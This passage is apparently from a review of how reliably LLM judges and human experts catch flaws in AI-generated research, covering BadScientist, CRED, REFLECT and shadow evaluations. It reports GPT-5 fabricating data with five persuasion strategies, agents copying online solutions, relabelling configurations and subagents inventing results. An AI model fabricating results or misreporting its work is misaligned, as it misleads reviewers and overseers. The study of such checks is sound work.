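ResearchArena's agents were supposed to do experiments, but in *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers without any. The model invented data, drew figures from it and wrote a complete paper around them, using either one of five strategies to make the work convincing or all five. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers without access to code or data.

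Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The higher mark, an average score of 7, came closest to reproducing the conference's 31.7% acceptance rate. They estimated that a paper scoring above the lower mark, 6.667, had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
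|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose favourable baselines | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The reviewers accepted GPT-5's fabricated papers at least as often as ICLR accepted real ones, whichever strategy GPT-5 used. Claiming extraordinary gains worked best, although such claims should make a reviewer more suspicious.

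Some LLM reviewers flagged an integrity concern in a paper and still gave it an accepting score. Depending on the strategy, o3 did this for 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. In three of the six set-ups, o4-mini accepted every paper it flagged, but it flagged only a handful in each.

In a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication. The reviewers raised concerns about 86% of the papers, up from 57%, but they also accepted more at the higher pass mark, 44% compared with 28% before. These acceptance figures combine real and fabricated papers, so part of the increase may have been justified. When the models only had to detect fabrication, without writing a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged 24% and 12%. The two models differed mainly in how often they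 flagged papers, and neither was much better than chance.

As one remedy, Jiang and colleagues recommend barring a flagged paper from acceptance unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This helps only if reviewers find the problem and follow the rule. ResearchArena's guidelines already told reviewers to reject papers whose numbers disagreed with the results file. Yet the compiler paper that claimed 87 benchmarks averaged 5.33 from the three reviewers who had its artifacts, one of the highest scores in the study. Reviewers could give only even scores, and anything below 6 meant rejection. An average above 4 therefore means that at least one reviewer gave 6 or more, and either missed the mismatch or ignored the rule.

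*BadScientist* doesn't show that people would have done better, because no human reviewed the fabricated papers. The LLM reviewers it tested are also now old. A paper's text can also contain more evidence of fabrication than these reviewers used. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a detector that checks a paper's tables for mismatches between the wording and the numbers. It identified fabricated papers with few false alarms and without access to artifacts, although it did less well on papers from generators not used in its development. Its developers recommend using it to choose which papers a person should examine.

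### An audit without the results

*BadScientist* itself almost certainly went through an automated code audit at Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference for research led by AI agents. The conference's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by Claude Code, covers a submission numbered 284. The report names no authors, but it calls the software BadScientist and gives the same acceptance rates and pass marks as Jiang and colleagues. The study's project page, *BadScientist* (2025), also lists a Best Paper Award from the conference. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three LLM reviewers assessed each of 253 complete submissions, and a human expert also assessed the 79 with the highest scores.

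Claude Code found that the program was structurally complete and matched the methods in the paper. But the results were on an external website, and the submission included neither the calibration data nor a script to calculate the acceptance rates. The auditor couldn't confirm any of the figures from the files and rated the submission as high risk. The rating is a reasonable warning about the files, but it isn't evidence that the results are false.

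The audit also wrongly lists as a critical problem that the models gpt-5, o3, o4-mini and gpt-4.1 did not exist. OpenAI had released all four by the date of the audit. Claude Code was apparently relying on outdated training data, because it described the models available in January 2025, nine months before the audit. Research agents often use recent models and datasets, so a judge that doesn't look them up could easily repeat this mistake.

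Missing files can also lead to false confirmation. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that agents trying to reproduce published results in SocSci-Repro-Bench sometimes returned the number printed in the original paper when the necessary materials were missing. An evaluator who saw only that number would think the result had been reproduced.

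### Flaws that the artifacts don't settle

A judge with complete artifacts can usually tell whether training included test data or whether an experiment took place. Artifacts help less with an underpowered experiment, because the paper often describes it accurately. In one Codex paper, the agent tested a single image model on a single small dataset, CIFAR-10, and the logs would only confirm this. The judge still has to decide how much evidence the conclusion needed, which depends on how general the claim is and what other researchers in the field would expect. Statistics can help with part of this, such as how many runs are needed to detect a given difference, but can't determine which datasets or models a claim should cover.

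LLM judges may be too generous about flaws in method. In *ResearchArena*, reviewers with and without access to artifacts both gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which the Cornell researchers say human reviewers would not count as a strength. Honesty matters when deciding whether to trust an agent, but it doesn't make a small experiment more informative. The human reviewers in *FARS* had to judge the two separately. They treated 16 of 21 reports of fabricated results as integrity violations, but recorded many criticisms of experimental design only as weaknesses.

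Weak baselines fall between the two kinds of flaw. The artifacts can show that an agent gave a baseline less training time than its own method, but not that it should have used a different baseline. A Claude Code paper on data cleaning closely resembled earlier work called ShapleyPipe but neither cited it nor compared against it. No project file would have revealed the omission, so a judge would have had to search the literature, recognise the similarity and decide that the comparison was essential. The three reviewers with artifacts had instructions to run at least five searches each, but still gave the paper an average score of 5.33.

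### Whether the idea is new

Judging novelty also requires searching earlier work, then deciding how different an idea must be to count as new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the judge's instructions can affect this decision.

Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* used the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 to find ideas whose novelty was fairly certain. The researchers kept only accepted papers that were rated in the top tenth of their research area and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. This left 154 ideas. They paired each with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received only the name of the research area and a request for something novel, and assumed that the human idea was the more novel of the two. To check this assumption, a computer science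 professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were human. The professor chose the human idea every time.

Six LLM judges then chose the more novel idea in each pair. Each judge saw every pair six times, three times in each order, and a split vote counted as a failure. One version of the instructions stated that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and the judge had to identify which was which. Another version did not mention reviewers, and the judge only had to identify the novel idea. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower when the instructions did not mention reviewers, and fell below 50%.

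This gap amounts to 81 of the 154 pairs, and the verdict changed on 86 pairs altogether. Let a be the number of pairs that GPT-5.4 judged correctly only when the instructions mentioned reviewers, and b the number it judged correctly only when they didn't. Then

a − b = 81 and a + b ≤ 86

so b can be at most 2. Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions, but here nearly all of them went one way. Some may have been split votes rather than definite wrong answers. In any case, the instability doesn't depend on the assumption about which ideas were more novel, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

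Giving the judges more evidence helped only a little. Adding five abstracts of related work raised accuracy for only some models, by at most 16 points, and sometimes misled the judges. One judge had correctly called an idea novel, but after seeing separate papers on the two concepts the idea combined, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination of existing parts. Sternlicht and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, whether single ideas were novel. It scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

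LLM judgements of novelty have some value. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an average F1 of 0.89 on single ideas under the standard instructions. But Sternlicht and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases. Most research is less clear-cut, and human reviewers also disagree about its novelty.

Other studies find that LLM judges tend to be generous. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that judges avoid calling an idea "not novel" and look for some new aspect even when there is none. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports that judges rated research questions written by language models as highly novel, while experts preferred questions drawn from real papers. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) finds that judges tend to choose "medium novelty" even when their own reasoning supports a different verdict. Its correction method improved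 performance by 22% on average, so some of the error seems to arise when judges turn their reasoning into a rating.

An evaluator who uses such a judge to compare two research agents could easily mistake an effect of the instructions for a difference between the agents. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family and found that a change in the instructions alone reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The share of pairs that the stronger model won also shifted by up to 29 points.

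## How often judges are right

A small change in a judge's instructions can reverse its verdict, so evaluators need to measure how often the verdicts are correct before they rely on them. This requires submissions with known defects. Evaluators can plant errors in work that seems sound, collect papers whose authors have admitted an error, or have experts grade the same work as the judge.

| Test | Source of the correct answers | What it measures | Main weakness |
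|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The testers' list of changes | Recall for each type of error | Real errors may be harder to find |
| Withdrawn papers | The authors' explanation of what went wrong | Recall on real, serious errors | No sound papers, so no false-alarm rate |
| Expert grades | Experts' scores or comments | Whether the judge does about as well as another expert | Experts overlook errors and disagree |

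Precision is hard to measure with any of these tests. A paper with one planted error may already have contained others, so a complaint that isn't on the testers' list may still be correct, and someone has to check it.

### CRED: one known error per paper

The highest recall comes from a test on economics papers, reported in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). These two economists run a project at the University of Zurich that used AI to write 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a law. Having experts check every paper would have cost too much, so they looked for an automated judge and a way to measure its reliability.

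Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began with a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists types of error that can occur in a policy evaluation. Suppose a paper states that it used data from the US Census Bureau, ran a certain kind of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these statements is either true or false, and a reliable judge should report any that is false. The codebook is at version 0.92, and they don't claim that it covers every error.

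In the main test, each paper contains a single known error from the codebook, and recall is the share of these errors that a judge detects. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have tested 80 combinations of models, software and settings. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, detected about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models detected five in six. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. The price of a given level of recall had also fallen steeply by then.

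The 99% applies only to papers with one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also ran 18 configurations on papers with two errors, and found that recall fell when a paper had more than one. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator does with the result. If a paper has five errors and a judge finds each independently with probability 0.6, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

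but the chance that it finds all five is

0.6⁵ = 8%

An evaluator who rejects any paper with a serious error would lose little, but one who accepts papers after the agent corrects the listed errors would usually be accepting a paper that is still wrong.

Recall also doesn't measure how many of a judge's other criticisms are justified. A judge can raise its recall by making more criticisms, as o3 did in the test by Jiang and colleagues. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert check the precision of findings from Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it, but the newer model may be more or less precise.

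The judges' confidence scores were poorly calibrated. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the findings it gives 90% confidence are correct, so an evaluator can send only the doubtful cases to a person. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that the scores aren't yet good enough for deciding when human review is unnecessary.

The results may not carry over to other fields. Policy evaluation papers usually have a dataset, a regression and an estimated effect, whereas a machine-learning submission may contain thousands of lines of original code. The choice of model also makes a large difference in other fields. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, a newsletter on AI in science, reports that Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found that three frontier models' detection rates differed by up to 50 percentage points.

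### REFLECT: small changes to an agent's work

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that answer a question by searching the web and writing a report with citations. They made each test case in four steps:

1. They took a transcript or report from a strong agent and checked that a particular fault was absent from a chosen step or passage.
2. A language model rewrote that step or passage to introduce the fault and left everything else unchanged.
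3. Automatic filters removed pairs in which the edit had changed nothing of substance or damaged the format.
4. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version contained the fault, that the original did not, and that no other major fault had appeared. Their kappa was 0.86.

The result was 472 pairs. Each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure. The table gives the success rates of four of the 14 judges. Groundedness here means that the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claim.

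| Type of error | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all types | 45.7% | 26.4% | 37.1% | 19.3% |
| Tool use, all types | 27.3% | 54.5% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Tool use: structure | 36.4% | 63.6% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 28.4% | 59.7% | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Tool use: groundedness | 24.1% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| Final report, all types | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.0% | 35.0% |
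| Final report: faithfulness | 43.4% | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Final report: synthesis | 65.5% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

No judge exceeded 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use or 47.5% on final reports. These success rates are best read as the share of cases in which the fault was enough to lower the judge's score. Comparing them with a coin toss is misleading because a judge can also give both versions the same score, which counts as a failure. One weaker judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 0% on reasoning. It must have given most pairs the same score, since it can't have preferred the altered version every time by chance.

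The best judge depends on the type of error. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did best on reasoning but had about half the success rate of the leading judges on tool use. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% on the structure of tool use, but that category appears to have only 11 cases, since all the percentages in its row are multiples of one eleventh.

Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of grading. The judge scored either a whole transcript or report, or a single step or passage.

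| Judge and material | Whole, no rubric | Whole, with rubric | Part, no rubric | Part, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, transcripts | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcripts | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

For transcripts, grading a single step gave most of the benefit, and adding a rubric to that gave no further improvement. For reports, both judges did much better with the rubric and the shorter passage together than with either alone. Grading the whole transcript or report worked better for faults that depend on context, such as a report that drifts from the question.

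Grading in parts has a drawback that this test doesn't measure. In ordinary use nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge has to grade them all and could wrongly flag any of the sound ones. If a sound transcript had 40 steps and the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, there would be a 55% chance of at least one wrong flag.

Evaluators also use judges to pick the best of several attempts. When the judge had to pick the original from a group with four to seven altered versions, accuracy fell further, especially for transcripts. This makes sense, because scoring just one altered version too high can make the judge pick the wrong one.

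### Papers that their authors withdrew

An earlier test, Zhang and Abernethy's *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), used errors that nobody had planted. It started with papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server by September 2024. In 6,018 cases, the stated reason was a critical error, such as a flawed experiment or a mistake in a proof. Many withdrawal notes gave little detail about the error, so Zhang and Abernethy used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the 2,190 that clearly specified it. Further selection left 1,225 papers, and a random fifth of these, 245, became the test set.

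Zhang and Abernethy asked models to look for critical problems instead of writing full reviews, and used an LLM judge to evaluate the answers. The leading reasoning models performed best, but the two researchers still recommended human oversight.

The errors are real and were serious enough for the authors to withdraw their papers. But the final set contains only a fifth of the candidates, and the selection favours errors that an author can explain in a short note, such as a wrong step in a proof, over problems like a collection of weak experiments. The notes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Every paper has a known error, so a judge that called all papers defective would have perfect recall by paper. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the judge found the stated error, and even then a different complaint could be a second real error that the authors never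 mentioned.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also criticizes this test and a similar one for using prompts designed specifically to extract errors. They measured whether a model can find an error when told to look for one, but a system writing an ordinary review may not look as hard. *Beyond Imitation* instead describes a method that uses a map of each paper's contents and their connections to plant errors and rate their severity. Severity matters because a judge that finds many trivial errors and misses a fatal one can still have high recall. Testers can also ask where the error is, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) do in *FLAWS*, a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, so that a judge doesn't get credit for a vague suspicion.

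### How closely a judge can match experts

Evaluators can test a judge on ordinary work, with its real faults, by comparing the judge with experts. The PaperBench judge's F1 of 0.83 comes from such a comparison. The comparison is fair only if the judge and the experts are answering the same question, which was doubtful when Do and colleagues gave their judges stricter instructions than they gave their annotators.

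Even a perfect judge won't agree completely with an expert, because experts don't agree completely with one another. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes the results, has data that help show how much agreement is possible. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) sets out a plan to have GPT-5 Pro rate 59 papers on the same criteria as the human evaluators. Most papers have two human evaluators, who rate each criterion from 0 to 100, so agreement between them is a natural standard for the model.

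Suppose each expert's rating is the paper's true quality plus some independent error, and the errors are equally large for all experts. If the ratings of two experts have a correlation of ρ, then a judge that knows the true quality exactly would have a correlation of

√ρ with one expert

√(2ρ / (1 + ρ)) with the average of two experts

If ρ is 0.5, these come to 0.71 and 0.82. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 with one expert agrees with that expert about as well as a second expert would, and a judge above 0.5 may just be more consistent than people are. A correlation of 0.9 with one expert would be suspicious, because it would mean the judge was also reproducing that expert's errors. This could happen if the model had seen the published evaluation. Reinstein and colleagues plan a second phase with papers whose human evaluations aren't yet public, which would rule this out.

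Experts overlap even less in the specific problems they raise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, compared with 25.8% for another human reviewer. An evaluator who treated one expert's review as a complete list of defects would conclude that both AI and human reviewers miss about three-quarters of them.

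The scientists judged each criticism on its merits, so an AI reviewer could get credit for a problem that no human had mentioned. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. The scientists attributed many of these errors to the AI reviewers knowing too little about a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long documents, and exaggerating minor problems. This procedure can't reveal a flaw that no reviewer noticed.

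*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five grading methods on persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks, and responses to attempts to make a model behave harmfully. It measured error as the average gap between the judge's score and the expert's, as a share of the scale's range, so being one point off on a scale from 1 to 5 is an error of 25%. Judges given a single complete rubric had errors 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline judges, and they matched or beat non-expert human graders in a small pilot. Dividing the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods.

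This seems to conflict with REFLECT, where grading in parts helped, but Wang and colleagues divided the work being judged, while Dev and colleagues divided the grading criteria. The two studies also measured different things. An expert's overall score for an essay depends on how its strengths and weaknesses balance, and a judge that scores each criterion separately may combine them differently. Finding one altered step in a transcript mainly requires looking closely at that step. Research evaluators may therefore do better with a single rubric if they want an overall rating, and by dividing the submission if they want a list of defects. Neither study tested this on complete research submissions with code.

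### When the reference labels are wrong

All these tests can misstate a judge's accuracy if the labels contain errors. Suppose a share ε of the submissions labelled sound are actually defective. If the judge has a recall of r on these and a true false-alarm rate of f, its measured false-alarm rate will be

(1 − ε)f + εr

With ε = 10%, f = 5% and r = 90%, the measured false-alarm rate is 13.5%, and two-thirds of the apparent false alarms are correct. Finding more of the hidden defects raises the measured rate, which makes the judge look less accurate.

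*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found that some programs labeled correct in a study by Jin and Chen were faulty. That study had reported that judges rejected many correct programs, especially when asked to explain and correct any faults. Farrag repeated it with six newer models and checked the labels. On one benchmark, the released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 that were supposed to be faulty. When Farrag ran the checks properly, all 252 failed, as did 26 of the 533 programs labeled correct. On HumanEval, whose tests did run, 17 of the 164 programs labeled correct failed a stronger set of tests.

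Farrag removed the programs whose labels the tests contradicted. The new judges still rejected some of the remaining "correct" programs, and when Farrag examined these rejections, many were justified. Altogether, 79 programs that had passed the first check of the labels were defective.

| Labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 10.6% | 16.0% |
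| After correcting the labels further | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Asking for an explanation and a correction still raised false alarms, but by 2.2 percentage points instead of 5.4. About two-thirds of the extra rejections under the longer prompt were correct.

The lower figures may be slightly too favourable to the judges. Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs that at least one judge had rejected. A defective program that all six judges accepted would still be labelled "correct", and accepting it would count as a correct judgement. To avoid this, an evaluator would also have to check a random sample of cases where the judge and the label agree. Farrag used the labels from the first check for the main analysis and treated the further corrections as a sensitivity test.

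Published research can also be an unreliable standard for grading AI. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in The Economist reporting that Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed, the human work was at fault about as often as the AI's, and its share of the errors grew as the models improved. A test that counted every difference as the AI's error would therefore become less accurate as the models improved.

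### What a flag or a pass means

Even when the labels are correct, how much an evaluator can trust a single flag or pass depends on how common defects are. The table shows how a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would perform on two batches of 1,000 submissions.

| | 10% defective | 84% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, flagged | 90 | 756 |
| Sound, flagged | 90 | 16 |
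| Defective, not flagged | 10 | 84 |
| Sound, not flagged | 810 | 144 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 98% |
| Share of unflagged submissions that are defective | 1.2% | 37% |

In the first batch, half of the 180 flags are wrong, so the evaluator can't reject submissions based on the judge's flags alone. But only 10 of the 820 unflagged submissions are defective. In the second batch, the flags are nearly always right, but more than a third of the unflagged submissions are defective. The second batch is closer to what evaluators of AI research have seen so far, since the judge that Lee and colleagues used failed 84% of their submissions on integrity.

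The Economist's article reports a very similar figure for the 1,000 economics papers. An AI judge found no paper free of errors, and found at least one severe error in 842. To estimate how many really had one, let π be the true share of papers with a severe error. The share flagged is then πr + (1 − π)f, which gives

π = (0.842 − f) / (r − f)

With a recall of 0.99, the share of papers with a severe error (π) is 83% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 70% at 50%, and 22% at 80%. So most of the papers would have a severe error unless the judge also flagged a large majority of the sound ones.

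The share of defective papers also depends on what counts as a defect. The Economist and the research-checking firm Refine had several AI models and a human reviewer examine 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. A judge that failed every paper with an issue would probably have failed all 100.

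### Why real errors are harder to catch

Farrag's results allow a rough comparison between planted and unplanted errors in similar programs. The six judges caught 99% of the planted faults. Each judge also gave a verdict on 79 programs with hidden, unplanted defects, making 474 verdicts. The change in the number of false alarms after Farrag corrected the labels implies that about 190 of these were rejections. Recall on the hidden defects was therefore about 40% when the judges gave only a verdict, and it was about 60% when they also had to explain and correct the fault. The true figures are probably lower, since Farrag found many of these defects only because a judge had rejected the program.

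The people who wrote and used the benchmarks had also missed the hidden defects. Some occur only with very large numbers, which a judge might reasonably ignore. But errors that survive in real work tend to be less obvious, because the author has usually noticed and corrected the others. Errors that a tester adds by changing one line of a finished program haven't been screened in this way. If the same is true of research papers, a judge with 99% recall on CRED would miss considerably more than 1% of the errors that agents make.

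The task can also make a judge appear more or less capable. In CRED, a judge must detect an error, while in REFLECT it must give the faulty version a lower score. A judge might detect a fault but treat it as too minor to affect the score, or mention it and still score the work highly, as some reviewers in *BadScientist* did. This probably explains part of the gap between the two tests. The best judges had reached about 83% on CRED by February 2026, so the age of the models in REFLECT is unlikely to be the only reason their success rates were below 55%.

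However, many of the poor results on research papers come from older models. Luo and colleagues tested a judge from a period when recall on CRED was far below its present level. Better access to evidence also helps. OpenAI found that a code reviewer had higher recall and precision when it could search the whole repository and run the code.

Newer models and fuller access may help less when the fault is an omission, such as a missing comparison with the most relevant earlier method. A planted error usually appears as a statement that the judge can check against another statement or a file. To notice a missing experiment, the judge must first work out which experiment should be there. In a test on economic theory papers (also described in The Economist), Alexis Akira Toda found that AI makes it cheaper to check a suspected flaw, but that evaluators still need a person to work out where to look.

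## What people find when they review the code and the checkpoints

A human expert with the code, the checkpoints and the transcript can read a project and rerun parts of it, and may notice that a necessary experiment is missing. A full review has six steps.

| Step | Defects it exposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the code with the baseline the agent received | Forbidden changes, such as an edited scoring script |
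| 2. List every change that could affect the score | Causes of the gain that the write-up leaves out |
| 3. Test the checkpoint again with new seeds and new questions | Lucky scores and overfitting to the test |
| 4. Remove the claimed innovation and retrain | A mechanism that did little |
| 5. Compare with the baseline at equal computing power and training time | A gain that came from extra computation or a weak baseline |
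| 6. Check the write-up against the transcript | Unreported runs, misattributed numbers and borrowed ideas |

The first two steps require only reading, so a reviewer who finds a serious breach there may not need to run anything. They also help the reviewer decide which slower steps are worth doing.

### Reading the changes

A diff lists every line that differs between two versions of the same files. A reviewer who compares the agent's files with the ones it started from will immediately see an edited scoring script, or a change like Gemini 3 Pro's relabelling of its model's configuration. A diff of the code doesn't cover datasets or weights, so the reviewer has to compare those separately.

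The reviewer then lists every difference that could affect the score, whether or not the write-up mentions it. An agent that credits its gain to a new loss function may also have changed the learning rate or the training data, and either change could explain the gain.

Scoring settings can also change the results. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested existing models on maths problems. Changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. One model's accuracy also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. If an agent measures its own method on one setup and copies the baseline's score from a publication, the setups alone could explain the difference.

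### Testing the checkpoint again

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that human researchers had released with claims of better reasoning. They ran each model ten times on the 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The table gives each model's gain, in percentage points, over the model it was built from.

| Model | Gain on 2024 questions | Gain on 2025 questions |
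|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | 7.3 | 0.1 |

These gains have standard errors of about 1.5 to 2.6 points, calculated from the spread over ten runs. DeepScaleR's improvement held up on both sets. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but repeated runs on the 2024 questions alone showed that Open-RS3 had improved little, if at all. The gains for LIMR and Oat-Zero held up on the 2024 questions but not on the newer ones, so a reviewer who reran them with new seeds on only the old questions would have confirmed both gains.

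### Retraining without the innovation

A retest can't remove luck in training or show which change produced the gain, so the reviewer also has to run an ablation.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which language models evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms and keep the highest-scoring candidate for each task. When its developers re-evaluated nine of these candidates, seven scored lower than they had during selection, though some only slightly.

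Too few runs can also make a sound method look bad. One evolved algorithm either solved its task, scoring about −130, or failed completely, scoring −200. It averaged −178.6 over three runs, two of which failed, but −144.9 over ten, eight of which succeeded. The original algorithm failed all ten of its runs. If the evolved algorithm's true success rate is 80%, about one set of three runs in ten will contain at least two failures. For an all-or-nothing task, the number of successes is more informative than the average score.

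The number of runs needed rises steeply as the claimed gain gets smaller. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain, the number of runs needed with the innovation, and again without it, is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level. When runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs on each side of the comparison, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs 99.

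A submission usually contains several changes. Testing six changes by removing each in turn requires seven versions of the method, including the full one, or 112 training runs at 16 runs per version. Even this can mislead if two changes do the same job, because removing either one has little effect while the other remains. A reviewer often can't establish whether a small gain is real, and can only conclude that the submission hasn't shown that it is.

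### The comparison and the record

A reviewer comparing a method with its baseline has to adjust for training time, as Owen and Bye did in InnovationEval, and check whether the baseline was the right one. In an example from Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems from 64.3% to 76.9%, but the model's developer had already released an instruction-tuned version that scored 82.9%. The 12.6-point gain is real, but it is weak evidence that the new training method is better than the ordinary one.

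The last step is to read the write-up alongside the transcript, find the run behind each reported result, and look for runs and sources that the write-up omits. Sometimes a problem is visible only in the transcript, because code copied from a good solution looks like good code and passes the tests. When METR tested an agent on open-source software tasks in 2025, the agent sometimes found the human solution online.

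### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One author of each paper then reviewed the agent's attempt as if for the conference, which made the reviews unusually well informed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access.

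One question was whether researchers could describe and control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
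| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper. The agent had studied five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, and Africa thought it had picked them by hand without a principled reason. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. This is potentially circular, because training a model on cheerful text will make it use cheerful words whether or not its personality has changed in any deeper way. Africa also pointed out that the paper lacked a control model fine-tuned on general instructions, which would have shown whether the effects were specific to the traits.

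The agent with the tabular problem tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but a few failures can't rule out the signals it hadn't tried.

Nguyen also recognised the detector that the agent recommended instead. The main text and the appendix described it differently, but both descriptions matched an existing method or part of one. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful change above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.76 in synthetic tests but only 0.60 on real data.

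Any careful reader could have noticed that the main text and appendix disagreed, but recognising the earlier methods and knowing which control was missing took knowledge of the field.

Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by their ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, and both said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also considered one finding significant, namely that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving very misaligned answers.

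Kirgis and colleagues separately examined the agents' code and the raw logs of their model calls, and found no significant reward hacking. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught the error each time and kept it out of the final draft. Both papers would probably have passed a review that checked only for honesty, but the reviewers rejected them for weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and poor writing.

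### What the AI reviewers found in the same papers

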